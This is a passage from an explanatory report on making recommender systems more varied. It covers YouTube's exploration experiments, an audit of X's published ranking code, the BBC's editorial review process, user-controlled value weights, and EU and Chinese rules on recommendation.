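The drawbacks were small. Comments fell with both the sliding window and the division by category average, even when people spent more time in the app. Whether that matters depends on the weight the company gives to comments. Some of the smallest differences could be due to chance.

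People's viewing changed less than their recommendations. When the researchers divided scores by the category average in the main ranking, the number of narrower categories people were shown rose by 3.4%, but the number of broad categories they watched properly or responded to rose by only 0.4%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they use different categories, but they fit the finding by Chen, Chan and colleagues that people don't automatically consume the variety they are offered. The figures also don't show whether viewing spread over more of the platform's videos or whether users became more alike.

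### How much variety, and for how long?

YouTube has tested how the strength of a diversity rule affects its users. Wang and colleagues added a step at the end of its recommendation process that estimates what each person wants from the page. In the main experiment, there were two possibilities: videos from channels the person had watched before, and videos from new ones. The system fills the page from the top, choosing the video with the highest value of

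existing score × (estimated chance that the video satisfies the user)^γ

After placing each video, the system recalculates what the person wants as if they had rejected that video. Suppose it starts with a 70% chance that someone wants a new channel, and it places a new channel's video, which such a person would have a 40% chance of enjoying. Assuming the person rejects the video, Bayes' rule lowers the 70% to 0.7 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3), or about 58%. A familiar channel now has a better chance of getting the next place.

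The setting γ controls how much a video's likelihood of satisfying the user affects its score. At 0, that likelihood has no effect. At 0.02, the value YouTube used, a video that is twice as likely to satisfy the user scores only 1.4% higher.

This small push raised the number of daily users by 0.05%, which would be 500,000 people on a service with a billion daily users. It also raised a measure of enjoyment that combines viewing time, surveys and checks on quality by 0.09%. Users watched more new channels, returned to them more often and watched videos on a wider range of topics.

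Wang and colleagues then tried values of γ from 0.005 to 0.04. As γ increased, people's viewing became steadily more varied and the recommendations steadily less relevant. The number of daily users rose at first, peaked at about 0.02 and then fell. YouTube therefore chose the value at the peak. A public broadcaster that wanted to widen people's interests could choose 0.04 based on the same results, accepting fewer daily users for more varied viewing.

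Recommending new channels when users were more likely to want them also helped. The researchers compared pages by the system's estimate of how likely the user was to want a new channel. At around the 80th percentile of that estimate, people saw about as many videos from new channels as they would have without the change, but watched 4% more of them. The system had become better at choosing unfamiliar videos for people in the mood to explore. People were more likely to be in that mood late in a long session, perhaps because they had already caught up with the channels they knew.

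The gains in variety grew during the experiment, which the company describes as long-term without giving its length. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Li and colleagues' trials, which ran for up to 13 days. But the rule was running the whole time, so the experiment does not show that people had formed a habit that would last without it. After Spotify stopped giving two groups different podcast recommendations, most of the differences in their listening soon shrank.

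### From a stated value to a working rule

A team using any of these methods must still decide why it wants variety and how many lost clicks to accept. Stray and colleagues describe how a team might turn a value into a working rule, using the example of a news service that wants readers to understand several political perspectives. They base the steps on their experience of large platforms, since companies publish little about how they do this.

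1. **Look for unintended consequences.** The team reads research on earlier attempts and tests the idea with users. Some people react to opposing views by rejecting them, which would defeat the purpose.
2. **Develop a metric.** People rate sets of articles by whether they include constructive contributions from several perspectives. The team then trains a model to predict these ratings for new lists.
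3. **Compare designs.** The service could print articles with other viewpoints below each story, or it could change the ranking.
4. **Build the change.** If the team changes the ranking, the system has to score whole lists as well as single articles, which takes more computing.
5. **Test it and argue for it.** The team tries the change on old records and then in an A/B test, and negotiates with colleagues if another measure falls.
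6. **Set guardrails.** These stop other teams from undoing the work by accident.
7. **Keep monitoring.** The team checks both whether the lists are still varied and whether readers have actually become more tolerant of each other.

The plan assumes that readers see too little variety and that seeing more will make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence for both assumptions as mixed. A team could complete the first six steps successfully and find in the seventh that readers' attitudes had not changed.

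A guardrail can also fail to protect a gain in diversity if it compares each change only with the previous version. Suppose a new rule raises a diversity score from 0.40 to 0.50, and the company lets each later change reduce the score by up to 2%. After four changes that each reduce it by 2%, the score is 0.46 and almost 40% of the improvement is gone, although every change passed the test. Comparing each new score with the score at the rule's launch would prevent this.

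A team could also leave the ranking formula unchanged and favour variety when deciding which other changes to launch. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists this as an alternative to adding a value during training or when the system serves recommendations. This approach is slower, because the team has to wait for changes that happen to increase variety, but it avoids adding another rule to the system.

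They are more worried about what happens before these steps, when somebody decides that there is a problem to solve. Designers tend to notice problems that affect themselves and the people they know, so their moral views influence which values get a metric. An engineer who loves obscure music may notice that a service has stopped recommending it, but a team may not notice a lack of songs in a minority language if none of its members speak it.

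## Who besides engineers can see and choose the settings?

People outside a company may notice gaps in its recommendations that its team has missed, such as a lack of songs in a minority language. But they can't trace a gap to a setting without seeing the settings, which most companies keep private. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

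### What an audit of X's code found

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in September 2025. They traced each decision in the finished For You feed back to the programs and data behind it, setting aside code that the feed no longer runs. When a decision depended on something X had not released, they recorded a dead end. They sorted the components by how much of each an outsider can inspect.

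| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped before scoring |
| The rule, but not the values in live use | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Only a request to an outside service | The model that predicts likes and replies |
| Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts |

The audit found 13 dead ends. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the prompts that X's language model Grok uses to label posts as spam or low quality, and the criteria for labeling a post evergreen. Evergreen posts have extra routes into people's feeds if those routes are switched on.

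The values of 30 signal weights are also missing. Each weight is zero by default. If the live service used those defaults, every post would score zero, so it presumably gets other values from outside the code. For 22 of the weights, the code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell whether the corresponding action helps or hurts a post.

Bekavac and Mayer could still learn something about whose interests the system has served. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, but nobody outside X can tell how much difference it makes.

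Old code can mislead outsiders too. The release still contains parts of the 2023 system, which refer to 36 settings no longer defined anywhere. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code the feed runs, they would have counted these as further dead ends and reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

Grok can label a post as left, right or neutral, and X can log how many posts of each kind it showed a particular user. A comment in the code says the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release to contradict this. A team could use these counts to check whether feeds were politically one-sided. But the counts would also be a record of the political material X had shown an identifiable person, which is a reason to be cautious about collecting them.

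### The weights X published in August 2026

The zeros in the audit and the weights that X published in August 2026 come from different systems, so they do not conflict. X put a rewritten recommender in a separate repository in January 2026 and later added the weights there. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the new version, because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older code. The new weights therefore can't supply the values missing from the 2025 system, but they do show which kinds of engagement X rewards in the newer one, which the audit could not determine for the older one.

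The newer code also contains settings for variety. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X keeps the full score of an author's first post in a feed but multiplies the second by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34, with a minimum of 0.25. If an author has four posts that each score 0.50, the fourth falls to 0.17, below another author's post that scores 0.20. X then uses a determinantal point process to choose a varied set from the top 150 or so posts. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance, with higher values favouring score over variety. X has set it to 0.65, and anyone can now argue for a lower value.

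Predicting what would happen if the setting were lower is harder. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the live model's learned parameters and the prompts for one of its AI components among the things X withheld. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered X's code not very informative because it is unclear what data the AI behind the feed relies on. Outsiders also need to confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

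Companies commonly have two reasons to withhold settings. Competitors could copy them, and people could exploit them. The risk of exploitation is greater for some settings than for others. If a filter removes posts with a spam score above 0.8, a spammer who knows the threshold can rewrite a post until it scores 0.79. Someone who knows the weight of a reply still has to write something people will reply to, though that could be a deliberate provocation. X's August release roughly fits this distinction. It includes the weights, but *What's missing* reports that X replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99.

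Published code can help most when researchers combine it with evidence of what users see. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own research, which found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Such a study can reveal a skew but not its cause. With the code, the live settings and the logs, researchers could test whether the skew came from the choice of candidates, the signal weights or the treatment of paid accounts.

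X has also invited outsiders to change the settings. Its engineers will consider code submitted by the public, according to the report in Slashdot. But only people who can program can contribute this way, and X decides which changes to accept.

### Editors at the BBC

The BBC involves editors before a recommender system reaches the public. In the process it used in 2023, editors, data scientists and product managers chose the model together, which let editors compare a more accurate model with one that covered more of the catalogue. Editors then listed difficult items, such as stories about politics, legal cases or distressing events, and data scientists fed the list to a prototype. Editors scored the prototype's suggestions and commented on them. The data scientists adjusted the model or added rules, and the cycle continued until the scores reached a threshold. The BBC then monitored the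 system and released it only if its quality stayed high enough for a set number of consecutive weeks.

This gave editors the power to stop a launch, which the fairness teams in Yan and colleagues' interviews usually lacked. The editors had less influence after a launch, because the BBC still judged its live recommenders by how often people clicked. An editor could reject a system that put a comedy clip beside a report of a murder, but if two systems passed review, the one with more clicks would look more successful.

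Some of the BBC's choices were meant to increase variety. The team tried to offer a varied mix across each page but did not require it within each row. A row of comedies was acceptable if the next row had documentaries, although the comedy row would score badly on intra-list distance. To reduce popularity bias in one recommender, data scientists used inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight in training to choices of items that people had little chance of seeing. If a thousand people saw a hit and ten saw an obscure programme, one play of the obscure programme would count as much as a hundred plays of the hit.

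The BBC had not measured how working with editors affected its recommendations, so its experience is better evidence that the process is workable than that it widens the range of what people see. Editors might even narrow that range by removing anything that could embarrass the organisation.

The process may also be hard to copy. The BBC makes or commissions everything in its catalogue, so an editor has already checked each item, and the remaining risk comes mostly from how the system combines them. A video platform doesn't have this prior check. Even at the BBC, editors could review only a sample of suggestions. They also had to learn enough about models to discuss trade-offs, while the data scientists had to learn what the editorial guidelines meant in practice. The staff kept logs of their decisions partly so that each profession could follow the others' work.

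### Asking the people affected

Editors speak for the public and for the organisation's standards, but musicians, minority communities and others affected by recommendations may want something different. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* recommends asking these groups to judge a measure. This involves them earlier than a survey about a finished product would, because the choice of measure influences which changes the team tries.

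Suppose a music service wants to help 1,000 little-known musicians and is choosing between two rules. The first recommends each musician 100 times to people chosen almost at random, and 0.5% of those people press play. The second recommends only 200 of the musicians, 400 times each, to people likely to enjoy their music, and 5% press play.

| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians recommended | 1,000 | 200 |
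| Total recommendations | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Total plays | 500 | 4,000 |

A team that measures catalogue coverage would choose the first rule. If it asked the musicians, it might learn that they care about plays and consider half a play each almost worthless. The second rule produces eight times as many plays, but none for 800 of the musicians. Asking them would therefore show the team that coverage is a poor measure, but it would also uncover a new disagreement among the musicians, which the service would still have to settle. The outcome may depend on which musicians the service invites, and those with managers or a trade association are easier to find.

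*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers' proposals to let juries of community members make decisions for a platform rather than only advise it. Engineers could explain what each rule would do, and the jury could then choose one without needing to understand the model. Its decision would change the recommendations only if the company had agreed to follow it.

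### Letting users set the weights

Users influence their recommendations because the system learns from what they do, but their behaviour can differ from the values they state. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study in which posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their stated values, while posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. One explanation is that people argue with posts that anger them, and the system responds to their replies by showing more such posts.

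People can influence their recommendations by marking posts they don't want. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight that Twitter gave such feedback in 2023, but thought explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. Without such controls, people invent workarounds, such as liking other things to try to see fewer unwanted posts.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested a more direct method based on Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which divides human values into 19 kinds, including caring, achievement and novelty. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user decides how much each value counts. In a simplified example, a user gives caring a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of −1. A post about volunteers that is rated 3 for caring and 1 for novelty scores 5, while a stunt video that is rated 0 for caring and 4 for novelty scores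 −4.

In one experiment with 141 people, the researchers took the weights from a questionnaire about each person's values. In another with 250 people, participants adjusted the controls themselves and watched their feeds change. The researchers then showed people two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by values and the other by engagement, without saying which was which. People could tell them apart, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

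The two versions also ordered posts very differently. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's τ between them was 0.06. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two versions ordered about 53% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected from random orders. People could recognise the feed that reflected their values, so the differences were not just noise.

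So this method can change whose values count in ordering posts, but it does not necessarily make recommendations more varied. Someone who gives weight only to caring could get a feed full of charity appeals, and if most people did the same, their feeds could also become more alike. The method only reorders posts that X has already selected, so it can't recover anything that an earlier stage left out. The effect of a user's choice also depends on which posts the language model rates as caring. The model's rating could differ from the user's own judgment of whether a post demanding stricter border controls expresses concern for others or hostility towards them.

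Some services already let people choose between algorithms. Bluesky users can subscribe to different feeds, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help them make their own. Instagram began letting people see and edit the topics that influence their recommended videos in December 2025. These topics are easier to understand than a list of 19 values, but they are also more limited. A user can ask for more woodworking videos, but can't stop Instagram from treating an angry comment as a sign of interest.

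Other new tools give people information but no choice. The August update to X included a page where people who post regularly can download a record of labels that may have limited the reach of their posts. The page was still a test, open to a random selection of accounts at least a year old, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). The record could help a poster challenge a mistaken spam label, but readers can't use it to find out what they are missing.

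Controls also have little effect on the whole service if few people use them. Suppose a hit fills half of all recommendations, and 4% of users choose a setting that removes it from theirs. The hit's share falls only from 50% to 48%. Those users get what they wanted, but the makers of other items gain little, and the default still decides most of what people see. The controls are still useful, since the default may serve a small group with unusual tastes worst.

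### Disclosure and choice under EU law

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time.

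A platform can give a plain explanation without publishing its weights. The sentence "we prioritise posts that you are likely to reply to" would be accurate whether a reply had a weight of 13.5 or 5.0, but that difference can change which post comes first, as in the earlier example with posts A and B. Article 27 may be more useful for revealing that a criterion exists than for revealing its weight. Bekavac and Mayer argue that X's extra routes for evergreen posts, if active, would plausibly count as a main parameter that X must disclose.

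Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Users can therefore avoid recommendations based on these predictions, but Article 38 doesn't let them choose what the platform uses instead.

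The effect on variety depends on what the platform offers instead of recommendations based on profiling. A chronological feed can be varied if a person follows varied accounts. A list of the most popular videos in the country would also avoid profiling, but everyone there would get the same list. In the Netflix simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues, a popularity list made viewing much more concentrated. An option meant to free people from a filter bubble could therefore increase homogenisation.

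Opting out may also come too late to undo some effects. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports research with nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the For You feed made users' political opinions more conservative. The effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. One possible reason is that people follow new accounts while they use the algorithm and still see those accounts in the chronological feed.

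Other parts of the law give power to regulators and researchers. Very large platforms have to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose, including risks to civic discourse and fundamental rights. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a system works, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study the risks. The law doesn't specify whether this data includes source code, so companies may object that sharing it would expose trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead ends to make precise requests, such as for the live values of the 30 weights. Researchers who got these values under confidentiality rules could study their effects without revealing them to spammers or competitors.

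Enforcement has so far dealt more with access than with ranking. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading checkmark design, failings in its advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these findings concerned how X weighted posts, but without data, researchers will struggle to establish whether the ranking breaks the law.

### China's rules against "information cocoons"

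Chinese law regulates the content of recommendations as well as their transparency. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to promote "mainstream values". They also require services to let people turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. They encourage services to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items, as many re-ranking methods do.

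From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies ran a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including "information cocoons", feeds that keep people within their existing interests. They told platforms to make recommendations more diverse and to stop pushing very similar content to keep users hooked.

This requirement has a stronger effect on whose values count than a voluntary control does, because companies can't decline it and users don't have to do anything. But the values are largely the government's. Users can use the tags to influence which interests the system considers, but not what counts as a mainstream value.

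The two aims can also increase one kind of variety while reducing another. Suppose each person's feed has ten videos about a favourite hobby, and the platform replaces two of them with news reports that the government approves of. Each feed now covers two subjects instead of one, so a regulator who counted categories would see an improvement. But if everyone gets the same two reports, people's feeds have also become more alike, and those two reports fill a fifth of all the places on the service.
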